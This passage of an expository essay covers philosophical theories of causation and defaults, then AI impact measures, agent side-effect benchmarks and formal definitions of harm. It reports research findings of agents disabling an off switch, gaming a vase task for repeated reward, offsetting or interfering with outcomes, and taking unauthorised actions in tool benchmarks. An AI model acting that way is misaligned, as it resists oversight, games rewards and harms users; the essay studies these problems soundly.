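N depends on B, and B is still in the equation for S, so N partially mediates between B and S. The rule therefore requires the model to include N.

| Night | B | P | N | S | S if there had been no patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
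| Nobody tries to break in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A burglar tries to break in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The patrol passes the but-for test on the night a burglar tries to break in, but not on the quiet night. McDonald's test for causation does not allow a modeller to set B to 1 on the quiet night, because that would change N, which lies on the path from the patrol to the family's sleep. The patrol is therefore not a cause that night. The verdicts differ because a burglar came on only one of the nights, which can be established without a norm.

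The rule also justifies the extra variables in the story of the two rocks. The variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle partially mediates between Suzy's throw and the shattering, so a model that leaves it out breaks the rule.

One worry is that the rule requires endless new variables. A cue ball knocks another ball into a pocket only if nothing blocks it, so a model might seem to need a variable for blocking, and others for exploding or dissolving. McDonald replies that if there is no obstacle, nothing blocks the ball whether or not the player strikes it. A variable for blocking would then not depend on the strike, so it would not be a mediator. It would be one only if the model already had a variable for the presence of an obstacle. This answers the worry, but it also means the rule can only complete a set of variables someone has already chosen.

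It may also be hard to tell whether a model breaks the rule. McDonald suggests looking for an obvious missing variable and checking whether the model's verdicts match our intuitions. She admits that this is not ideal but points out that the rule itself is not stated in terms of intuitions. Still, norms influence people's causal intuitions, so a modeller who relies on this check may keep adding variables until the model reproduces a normative judgement.

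The rule does not change the verdict on the staged rescue, in which someone adds poison only because the antidote is already in the drink. The antidote still counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even with a variable for neutralized poison. McDonald thinks this verdict may be acceptable, since there was enough antidote to neutralize the poison. She adds that people may resist calling the antidote a cause for pragmatic reasons, because doing so would seem to give the bodyguard credit that he does not deserve if the antidote also led to the threat. She concedes that theories with a normative parameter have an advantage for anyone who insists that the antidote was not a cause.

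McDonald does not intend Evident Mediation to settle questions about omissions. The homeowner and her neighbour would still have to decide whether the neighbour belongs in the model.

### Nappo's doubts about a complete theory

Nappo (2016) argues in *Causal Models and Default*, a University of North Carolina thesis, that the normality ordering is unclear, faces counterexamples, and predicts conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgements are firm. The pen story may illustrate the last problem, because policy and frequency conflict there, yet Knobe and Fraser's participants had little doubt about the professor.

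Nappo concludes that no similar theory based on structural equations can be a complete account of what causes what, though causal models may still be useful for representing causal structure. Hall similarly regards the models as tools for describing a situation we already understand. Halpern and Hitchcock can explain many disagreements by saying that the speakers have different variables or norms in mind. Nappo replies that there are deeper facts about when speakers agree and disagree. If he is right, the homeowner and her neighbour might accept the same variables and defaults and still disagree about whether the omission was a cause.

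This conclusion damages a definition of causation more than it damages a method for inspecting judgements, since an incomplete list of someone's assumptions can still be worth reading. Nappo's complaint that the ordering is unclear applies to both, because a reader cannot properly dispute a default without knowing what it means.

### Defaults as undisturbed behaviour

Hall thinks cases like the patrol show that a theory of causation needs to distinguish default from deviant behaviour. Default behaviour, he says, is what a system does when nothing acts on it. This distinction rules out the patrol as a cause of the family's sleep on the quiet night if a test for causation may replace deviant behaviour with default behaviour but not the reverse. The family's sleep depends on the patrol only if there is a burglar, and the test may not add one because the street's default is to have none.

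McDonald lists Hall's distinction among the normative parameters, but in simple cases it seems factual. A lamp stays off if nobody touches the switch, and a satellite stays in orbit if nothing disturbs it. People can agree on these defaults whatever they think lamps and satellites ought to do, so an author could put them in the causal layer and test them along with the equations.

It is less clear what a garden does when nothing acts on it. In hot weather a flower bed dries out, so watering it is deviant and the neighbour's omission is not. But if the homeowner has a sprinkler on a timer, the garden gets water without anyone's help, and a dry bed is deviant. Suppose the neighbour has watered the flowers every summer for years. Her omission is deviant if she is part of the system, as the sprinkler is, but it is the default if she is an outsider. We can't tell where the system ends by observing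 the garden, and she and the homeowner would probably decide by asking what she had agreed to do. Hall's defaults are therefore factual only once someone has chosen the boundaries of the system, much as the equations are factual only once someone has chosen the variables.

A factual default also doesn't explain why participants rated the professor and the assistant differently. Pens stay on the desk if nobody takes them, so both people deviate from the default, whatever the department's policy is. Anyone who uses only Hall's defaults has to attribute the difference in ratings to pragmatics or bias.

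Other theories make the distinction between default and deviant values part of the causal model. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, a causal model includes this distinction alongside its variables and equations. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, uses it to decide which chains of consequences count as causal processes. We can trace a process by following either all and only the deviant consequences of a cause or all its potential consequences, deviant or not.

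Labels on single values are much shorter than a ranking of whole worlds, and a critic of the neighbour could dispute the label on "does not water". But two labels cannot express that malice is worse than negligence, a comparison Halpern and Hitchcock needed for Anne's petrol and Bob's cigarette. Readers also cannot assume that everything in such a model is factual unless its author explains what makes each value a default.

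### Normality as part of what would have happened

Halpern and Hitchcock let the equations alone determine which counterfactuals are true. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, argues that they also need a normality ordering because their theory of counterfactuals is incomplete. He proposes a single ranking of worlds to replace both the equations and the ordering. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds in which A holds.

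The disjunctive forest fire shows what such a ranking has to do. By Halpern and Hitchcock's equations, the forest would still have burned without the match, because of the lightning. There are four worlds without a match:

| Lightning | Fire | Obeys F = max(L, M)? | Lightning as it actually was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

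Huber gets the same answer from two constraints on the ranking, which he models on David Lewis's rules for comparing possible worlds. One penalises worlds that violate an equation, as the last two do. The other favours worlds that match the actual facts, which puts the first world ahead of the second. A ranking by typicality would instead favour the second world, because lightning is unusual, and we would wrongly conclude that the forest would not have burned. Huber shows that, with both constraints, the single ranking preserves everything the original model implied about counterfactuals, laws and causes.

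Huber wants an objective theory. He observes that Halpern and Hitchcock's normality seems partly subjective, while causation seems objective, and he interprets his own ranking objectively. Moral rules and office policies therefore cannot simply be entries in that ranking. If they were, changing a policy could change the answer to whether the forest would have burned, and a critic could not reject the norm without also disputing a prediction.

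Huber also raises a question about how to test the equations. Scientists usually use variables that apply to a whole population, so they can give ibuprofen to one group and see whether their pain goes away. Huber's variables describe a single occasion, such as whether one person takes ibuprofen at noon on a certain day, and he accepts that this may lose some connection to science. Halpern and Hitchcock's forest fire is also a single occasion. Someone who later holds a match to the same wood gets good evidence about what would have happened, but cannot repeat the original fire.

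Menzies ties counterfactuals to the normal behaviour of a kind of system. McDonald points out that human norms partly govern some kinds of system, so on Menzies's 2004 account what causes what may depend on people's attitudes. Menzies later suggested that such systems would not be legitimate to use. On his approach, the homeowner and her neighbour could argue about whether the garden was the kind that someone looks after, while on Huber's they would have to argue about the objective ranking. Huber's approach would also require any appeal to a promise to be handled separately, perhaps in pragmatics.

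### A dispute about rescue at sea

Fischer accepts Blanchard and Schaffer's criticism of defaults as a way to distinguish stories with the same equations, but he defends defaults as a way to represent disagreement. He thinks the dying flowers are a poor example, because philosophers such as Moore, who deny that omissions are causes, need not think absences are more normal than actions. Living people breathe more often than not, and morality requires us to help someone whose life is in danger. Moore's objection is about what causation is, so ranking absences as always more normal would attribute to him an opinion he probably does not hold.

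Fischer's example is a dispute over why more refugees and migrants died crossing the central Mediterranean in 2016 than in 2015. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, reported that rescue missions close to Libya encouraged people to cross and allowed smugglers to use overloaded, unseaworthy boats. Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, answered that other factors had made crossings more dangerous, including the supply of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias. It also blamed an omission by European states, which had pulled back from rescue at sea at the end of 2014. Charities then sent their own ships to fill the gap.

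Suppose that each side left out the possibilities it did not take seriously, as Blanchard and Schaffer recommend. If one side's model had no variable for state rescue missions, readers could not tell why. That side might believe that the missions made no difference to the number of deaths, or that resuming them was out of the question. The first is a factual claim that evidence could refute, while the second is partly a judgement about what states should do.

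Fischer therefore wants both sides to use one model that includes all the disputed variables and to state their defaults separately. A humanitarian would make rescue the moral and legal default, and an opponent might choose no rescue. Hall's definition would not settle the dispute, because a sea that everyone leaves alone has no rescue ships, while a sea with a standing rescue service has them.

The shared model would also show what Frontex still has to prove. Nobody can feasibly test its claim by withdrawing the rescue ships, so Frontex compared 2015 with 2016, when charities ran more missions. Fischer points out that this comparison supports the claim only if nothing else that affects the danger of crossing changed.

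## Baselines and weights in AI impact measures

An AI impact measure that compares the world with its starting state also counts changes the AI did not cause. Frontex's comparison of 2016 with 2015 has the same weakness. Designers have tried other baselines, but each of the main ones can reward unwanted behaviour.

### The penalty formula

Most impact measures subtract a penalty from the reward for the task. At each time step t, the agent receives

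R(sₜ) = R_task(sₜ) − λ × d(sₜ, bₜ).

Here sₜ is the current state of the world, bₜ is the baseline state, and the deviation measure d turns the difference between them into a number. The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of deviation. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses a formula of this kind to describe most earlier proposals.

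Suppose that breaking a vase or some eggs gives a deviation of 0.5 and that λ is 10. The penalty is then 5 points, which outweighs the 2 points gained by taking a shorter path through the vase, but not the 50-point reward for making an omelette.

The agent also needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state for each action. This model belongs in the causal layer, since anyone who can try the actions can test it. The other parts of the formula combine facts with choices:

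| Part | What the causal layer supplies | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What would have happened if the agent had done nothing | Whether to compare with that, with the starting state or with something else |
| Deviation measure | Which states the agent can still reach, and how quickly | Which states count, how much, and whether gains count as well as losses |
| Weight λ | Nothing | How much task reward to give up for a smaller deviation |

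*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) similarly divides the problem into a baseline, a measure of impact and a model of the world.

### Sushi, a vase and three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The first was the starting state. The second, the inaction baseline, is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The third, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its last one.

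In the sushi task, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square further after each action, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a separate goal, and knocking the dish off the belt on the way doesn't slow it down. The starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to remove the dish, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The inaction baseline doesn't, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

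In the vase task, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. The agent loses 15 points if it leaves the vase off the belt, but if it puts the vase back, it loses only the few points that build up before the vase breaks. The agent therefore collects its 50 points and returns the vase to the belt. Undoing an earlier effect in this way is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoids it here because, after the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase intact.

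These are the scores for a deviation measure called relative reachability, in the version that accounts for how long each state takes to reach. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it removed the sushi or broke the vase.

| Task | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it off the belt | About 1 | 0 | About 1 |

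An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi task and 0.98 on the vase task. These two tests therefore show whether a penalty introduces new bad behaviour, but give little evidence of whether it prevents damage.

The vase task is also rather artificial. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said that in her first version the agent kept putting the vase back and rescuing it again to collect more reward. She stopped this by making the agent unable to catch up with a vase it had put back. She no longer thought highly of the test, and suggested that a better reward function would reward the agent for keeping the vase whole rather than for rescuing it.

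### What counts as a deviation

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It cannot distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones. If the agent breaks a vase, it can never return to a world with that vase, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking 99 more vases adds no further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an environment where a box blocks the agent's path to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. With the simple measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner regardless of the baseline.

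Relative reachability compares the options that remain. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states s in the set S:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

Pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the side, so it receives a larger penalty. With this measure, the agent chose the better route under all three baselines.

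The average gives every state the same weight, so the result depends on how finely the modeller describes the world. Suppose a room contains a vase, which can stand in any of nine places or lie broken, and a fish, which is either alive or dead. There are 10 × 2 = 20 states, all reachable at first. Breaking the vase makes 18 of them unreachable, a deviation of 0.9. Killing the fish makes 10 unreachable, a deviation of 0.5. The vase counts for more only because the model includes its position. If the model included only whether the vase was whole or broken, both deviations would be 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a weight for each state, which people could help to set. This would at least make the comparison between fish and vases explicit.

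Another choice is whether to penalise every change in the agent's options or only losses. Krakovna and colleagues used a task in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. The agent is switched off in the inaction baseline, so staying on gives it more options, which only a measure that counts gains will penalise. But such a measure also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

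### Doors and delayed effects

The stepwise baseline did best on the two conveyor belts, but it handles delayed effects poorly. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground a few seconds later, doing nothing in the last step would not have saved it, so the simple stepwise penalty is zero. Designers deal with this by simulating the future from both the state after the agent's action and the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. When the agent lets go, the model predicts a broken vase in the first simulation and a whole one in the second, so the agent is penalized immediately.

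This repair doesn't give the agent a reason to prevent the damage later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to a shop. It opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline is what happens if the agent does nothing more, which includes the vase breaking, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The ordinary inaction baseline does better here because it compares the world with one in which the agent never opened the door.

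Closing the door also offsets an earlier action, and in this case we want the agent to do it. Krakovna's *Measuring side effects* (2019) lists four desirable properties of an impact measure, one of which is that it should not encourage the agent to undo the effects of achieving its objective. Writing as Vika (2020), she argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the stepwise baseline prevents useful offsetting as well as harmful offsetting. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, because that was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should not undo the rescue of the vase, because that was the objective.

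She proposed returning to the ordinary inaction baseline and letting the task reward protect the effects that people want. For example, an agent that received a point for every step the vase was whole would have no reason to put it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. They add that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The reward might also be so large that the agent ignores other damage.

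They suggest using a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent would leave alone the nodes reached by arrows from the goal, since these are the effects of achieving it, but could undo anything else. This would move part of the problem into the causal layer. It works for the door, since the open door is not an effect of reaching the shop. It seems to fail for a case discussed on AXRP, in which an agent sets up a nuclear power plant that causes pollution. The pollution is an effect of achieving the goal, but people would want the agent to clean it up. A causal graph can show that the plant produces both electricity and pollution, but not which of the two people want.

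### The baseline policy in the future-tasks method

The 2020 paper with the door example also tries to derive an impact measure from a reason for caring about side effects. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, someone may want to put flowers in the vase. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for staying able to do possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some goal state. A goal n steps away contributes γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1, and an unreachable goal contributes 0. The extra reward is the average of these contributions, weighted by the probability of each goal, and Krakovna and colleagues give all goals the same probability.

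On its own, this reward would make the agent take the sushi away, since some future tasks might involve sushi. To prevent this, the designer specifies a baseline policy, a rule for choosing actions that represents what happens by default, such as always doing nothing. The method then imagines a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy during the current task and now attempts the same future task. The real agent gets credit for a goal only when both agents could have reached it. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the credit is

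γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′).

When the reference agent does nothing, the person eats the sushi, so n′ is infinite for any goal that involves the sushi. The credit for those goals is then 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the sushi.

Krakovna and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no reward for the current task, some policy would earn more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does. An agent that follows the baseline policy has n = n′, so it earns γⁿ′ for every goal. No policy can earn more than that, because the extra reward for each goal is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The method therefore creates no incentive to interfere, provided that each action has only one possible result.

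In the experiments, an exact version of the method interfered with the sushi once per episode without a baseline policy and never with one. A version that estimated the rewards with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the policy and 0.05 times with it. The neural network version still had some side effects in the other tasks, including 0.22 per episode in the box task, compared with 1 for an agent without the extra reward.

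The proof does not cover chance events. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the person comes in to eat. The agent should leave the sushi for the person on days when they would have come, and avoid ruining it on other days. Averaging over both kinds of day gives the wrong comparison for each. Krakovna suggests giving the real agent and the reference agent the same random numbers. In a causal model, this means holding the exogenous variables at their actual values and changing only what the agent does. This is easy in a simulator, but outside a simulation nobody knows all those values.

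The definition also makes interference depend on a policy that someone has to supply. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of that policy to future work and note that it may not be obvious. For instance, if "doing nothing" means switching the agent off, it is unclear how to write this as a policy in an environment without a "do nothing" action.

### What happens by default and what should happen

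Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Krakovna and colleagues intend it to represent what happens by default, even if this is bad, because the agent did not cause it. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. The two aims conflict when an agent drives a car, since doing nothing on a motorway probably leads to a crash. An earlier paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the example of a winding road, where an agent with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because if it had done nothing, the car would have crashed and spilled the coffee anyway. A policy of following the road would be a better comparison, but they find it hard to define one without reference to the task.

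A reader of Vika's post asked whether a measure should also judge the baseline, since letting someone die seems different from letting someone live. She replied that if someone dies while an agent is doing nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She thought the word "killing" already suggested responsibility. This is the same dispute as the one about the neighbour and the dying flowers, since an agent that fails to water them has zero deviation from an inaction baseline, even if watering them is its job.

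Alex Turner, who developed a rival measure, asked in the same discussion how anyone would know what should happen. He also suggested training a simpler policy to represent what normally should happen and using it as the baseline. An agent could also be compared with one that always hands decisions to a human. Marklund and colleagues attribute this comparison to Kosoy, who proposed it in 2021 as a standard of performance. They point out that a baseline in the side-effects literature usually serves instead as a reference point for measuring change. An author who publishes a baseline should therefore state which role it has, because doing nothing may be a sensible reference point but a poor standard for driving.

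### Choosing λ

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, in each environment and kept the one that scored best on a performance function that represented the designer's true preferences and that the agent could not observe. The good results therefore show that a suitable weight exists in these small worlds, but not that a designer could find it without already having a complete statement of what they want. In the future-tasks experiments, Krakovna and colleagues instead chose the highest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90 per cent of it for the neural network version. This rule avoids the hidden performance function, but it means that the task nearly always takes priority.

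Lindner and colleagues also warn that the range of useful weights may be narrow. A cautious designer might start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it in steps until the agent does something useful. If the steps are too large, the first value at which the agent acts may already allow serious damage. The weight also has to convert between task reward and loss of reachability, which have no natural conversion rate. This makes λ hard to dispute in public, since few people have an opinion about whether it should be 3 or 10. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead let the user state a tolerable rate of bad outcomes, and their algorithm adjusts λ to meet it.

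### The dispute over value-agnostic measures

A value-agnostic measure would work without any information about what people want. In 2018, Turner included value-agnosticism in a list of requirements for impact measures. He reasoned that people need an impact measure in case an AI system fails to learn human values, so a measure that relied on learned values might fail at the same time. He later withdrew his support for grading measures by this list.

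The best evidence for such a measure comes from Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. According to *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals often preserves the ability to pursue the right one. In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), randomly generated goals were enough to make agents behave cautiously and still complete their tasks. This is impressive because random goals contain no information about the designer's wishes. But the comparisons were in gridworlds, where the designer had already chosen the few objects that existed and what the agent could do to them.

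By 2021, Krakovna thought a measure probably could not be both value-agnostic and useful, a view she credited on AXRP to Rohin Shah. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared a butterfly that changes next year's weather with someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. Both change a great deal, and it is hard to explain why only steering the hurricane should count as a side effect without mentioning what people care about. Krakovna also recalled Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This does not matter if the water is ordinary, but it may if the water is special to someone.

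In a more practical example, Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces 10 kilograms of toxic waste and another produces 15 kilograms of oxygen, with the same output. The system will choose the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a higher weight penalises the oxygen even more, and a very high one stops the plant. The penalty has to distinguish between the two kinds of waste. A chemist can establish that one is poisonous, but somebody must still decide that poisoning matters more than mass.

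Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme case, in which an AI system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass moved, killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

Turner's position in the 2020 discussion was more limited than his original requirement. He treated stopping an AI system from seizing power and preventing ordinary side effects as separate problems. He expected that solving the first would not require a detailed description of the world in human terms, but agreed that solving the second would, because the difference between running over pigeons and running over cats depends on people's values. A measure based on the agent's own options may also miss distant harm, such as breaking a vase on the other side of the planet, because this hardly affects what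 the agent can do.

Evan Hubinger, in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, doubted that impact measures would make a misaligned system safe. He instead wanted to separate an AI system's objective from the procedure that pursues it, and use impact measures to check that the procedure does not favour some objectives over others. Suppose a procedure could serve any of three objectives, and we measure how much better each would do than if the system did nothing. If the gains are 5, 5 and 5, the procedure has a large effect but is neutral. Gains of 9, 5 and 1 have the same average, but show that the procedure favours the first objective. Turner's penalty averages the sizes of such changes, whereas Hubinger proposed their standard deviation, which is 0 in the first case and about 3.3 in the second.

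Hubinger's measure still depends on values, because someone has to choose the objectives and put them on a common scale. One commenter pointed out that any competent procedure will help more with making paperclips than perpetual motion machines, so the standard deviation will be large even if the procedure is fair. Another doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an optimisation procedure from its objective, which would be a problem for the whole approach.

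If a useful impact measure must include values, building one may seem no easier than building a system that learns all human values directly. Krakovna was unsure about this, but thought that keeping the impact penalty as a separate part of the reward might make it easier to interpret, even if the designer learned the penalty from human preferences. The argument for a normality layer is similar, although learned weights would count as a declared parameter only if people could read them.

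### Side effects in tool-using agents

The measures described so far require the agent to observe the states of its world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that this limits them to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, since advanced agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can fully observe. Some recent work still uses the older formula. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) explicitly chooses the stepwise inaction baseline, explains why it rejects the other two, and penalises only changes for the worse. Because the paper states its baseline, a critic can raise the open door example without guessing which baseline the method uses.

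Benchmarks for agents that use software tools may define a side effect differently. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It defines an unwanted side effect as an action with lasting effects that the user did not authorise, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. An automatic check of the agent's actions determines whether it achieved the goal and whether it stayed within its authority. Of 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2 per cent included a violation. The rate differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar numbers of tasks, so task completion is a poor predictor of whether an agent will also take unauthorised actions.

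This definition replaces the baseline state with a rule about permission. Adding one calendar entry is a side effect if the user didn't ask for it, but deleting a thousand emails at the user's request is not. The choice is explicit and the benchmark's tasks are public, so readers can examine how the rule is applied. The rule probably needs the most interpretation when a request is ambiguous, and agents did worst on those tasks, with violations in 38.8 per cent of runs. If a user asks an agent to write to "Alex" and there are two people with that name, we can count a violation only after deciding whether the agent should have asked first.

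*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) focuses on who bears an effect. Agents can do each other favours that bypass the intended procedure and sometimes harm an absent team. In cases designed to tempt the agents, a penalty for harming that team reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. But the overall rate of favours also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents that asked for help fell by the same amount. The penalty made cooperation safer partly by reducing it, which is the trade-off that λ controls in the older measures.

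Tool developers can also declare some effects in advance. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools that lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent (using it twice has no more effect than using it once). These labels mostly concern facts, so they belong in the causal layer. Someone can test them by running the tool, but the protocol treats them only as hints.

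Repeated actions are a common problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents repeated a write in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. An agent can learn from a label that a second attempt will send a second email, but how serious that mistake is depends on the email's content and recipient.

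## Definitions of harm with a stated default

A second copy of an email has effects, but it harms someone only if it leaves that person worse off than in some other situation. A definition of harm therefore needs a causal model, a measure of people's welfare, and something to compare that welfare with. Two groups of researchers have written definitions that state the comparison separately from the causal model, one using a default action and the other a default level of welfare.

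Both groups discuss a case in which Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs, which he would enjoy, but decides to keep them. He would have been better off with them, yet it sounds wrong to say that Alice harmed him, because she merely failed to benefit him. Saying so sounds much less wrong if she had promised him the clubs.

### Comparison with a default action

The definition that philosophers most widely accept is the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it, which implies that Alice harms Bob. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula and let its user choose the comparison. If action a led to outcome y, its harm is

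h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)).

Here ā is the default action, U is the person's utility, and the sum covers every outcome y* that the default might have produced, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The max removes the cases in which the default would have been worse for the person, and a matching formula counts these as benefits. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the action's gain in expected utility over the default.

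Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, who are allergic to it. Richens and colleagues assume that being allergic is independent of whether a patient would have recovered anyway. With no treatment as the default and a utility of 1 for survival, the results are:

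| Treatment | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Gain over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An agent that only maximises survival is indifferent between the two treatments, but doctors prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues model this preference with an agent that maximises U − λh, where λ is its harm aversion. The agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit. If λ is 1, a death the treatment causes counts twice as much as a death it prevents, so treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. This λ is easier to discuss than the one in an impact measure, because harm and benefit are in the same units.

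A suitable value of λ may still be hard to guess. In another example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the extra $10 doesn't reduce the variance. It either increases the investment or, if it is more averse to risk, shrinks or cancels it. A harm-averse assistant never cancels, since that would harm Alice whenever she would have made more than $80. But it multiplies her investment by 20 unless λ is at least about 12. As a result, many people who thought they had chosen a cautious setting would get a reckless assistant.

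### The aripiprazole experiment

Richens and colleagues applied the penalty to a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model, which comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms and allows some patients to respond better than others. The default action is a dose of zero, so the drug harms a patient if it leaves their symptoms worse than they would have been without it.

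The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. As the dose drops just below 19.3 mg, harm falls much faster than the drug's effect. One lower dose halves the expected harm while reducing the effect by only 0.2 per cent, and an even lower dose cuts the harm by 90 per cent and the effect by 2 per cent.

These are large reductions in a very small quantity. In the fitted model, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points, which is why even a λ of 100 lowers the dose by only 2 mg. Richens and colleagues defend such a high weight by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. But their utility function includes only symptoms, so a side effect such as weight gain would not count as harm at any dose. To avoid side effects, a doctor would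 have to change the utility function, since raising λ would not address them directly.

### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add three things to a causal model: a variable for the outcome, a utility for each outcome, and a default utility d. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than d.
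2. There is an alternative act such that doing the actual act rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The phrase "rather than" makes the second condition contrastive. To check it, we replace the act with the alternative and see whether the person does better, and we may hold other variables at their actual values, as in Halpern's modified test for causes. Harm is strict if the act also meets a third condition:

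3. With nothing held fixed, the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome than the actual one.

The second condition matters because the default may be impossible to achieve. A patient with an incurable disease may have a successful operation that brings temporary relief. He is still worse off than the default of being healthy, but the surgeon has not harmed him, because nothing she could have done would have left him better off.

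A story about an autonomous car illustrates the third condition. The car detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead, but Bob, the autonomous car's driver, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less than a collision would. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle, and let the default be 1. Condition 1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. Condition 2 holds because Bob is unhurt if we remove the swerve but hold fixed that there was no collision. Condition 3 fails because, without the swerve, the car would actually have collided with the other vehicle. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the swerve was justified.

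Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have avoided both the fence and the other vehicle. If we add "alert Bob" to the car's possible actions and assume he is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict. Bob and the manufacturer use the same default but disagree about which actions the model should include and how well Bob drives, so their dispute is in the causal layer.

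In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also measure the amount of harm. If the actual outcome is o and the better one is o′, the harm is

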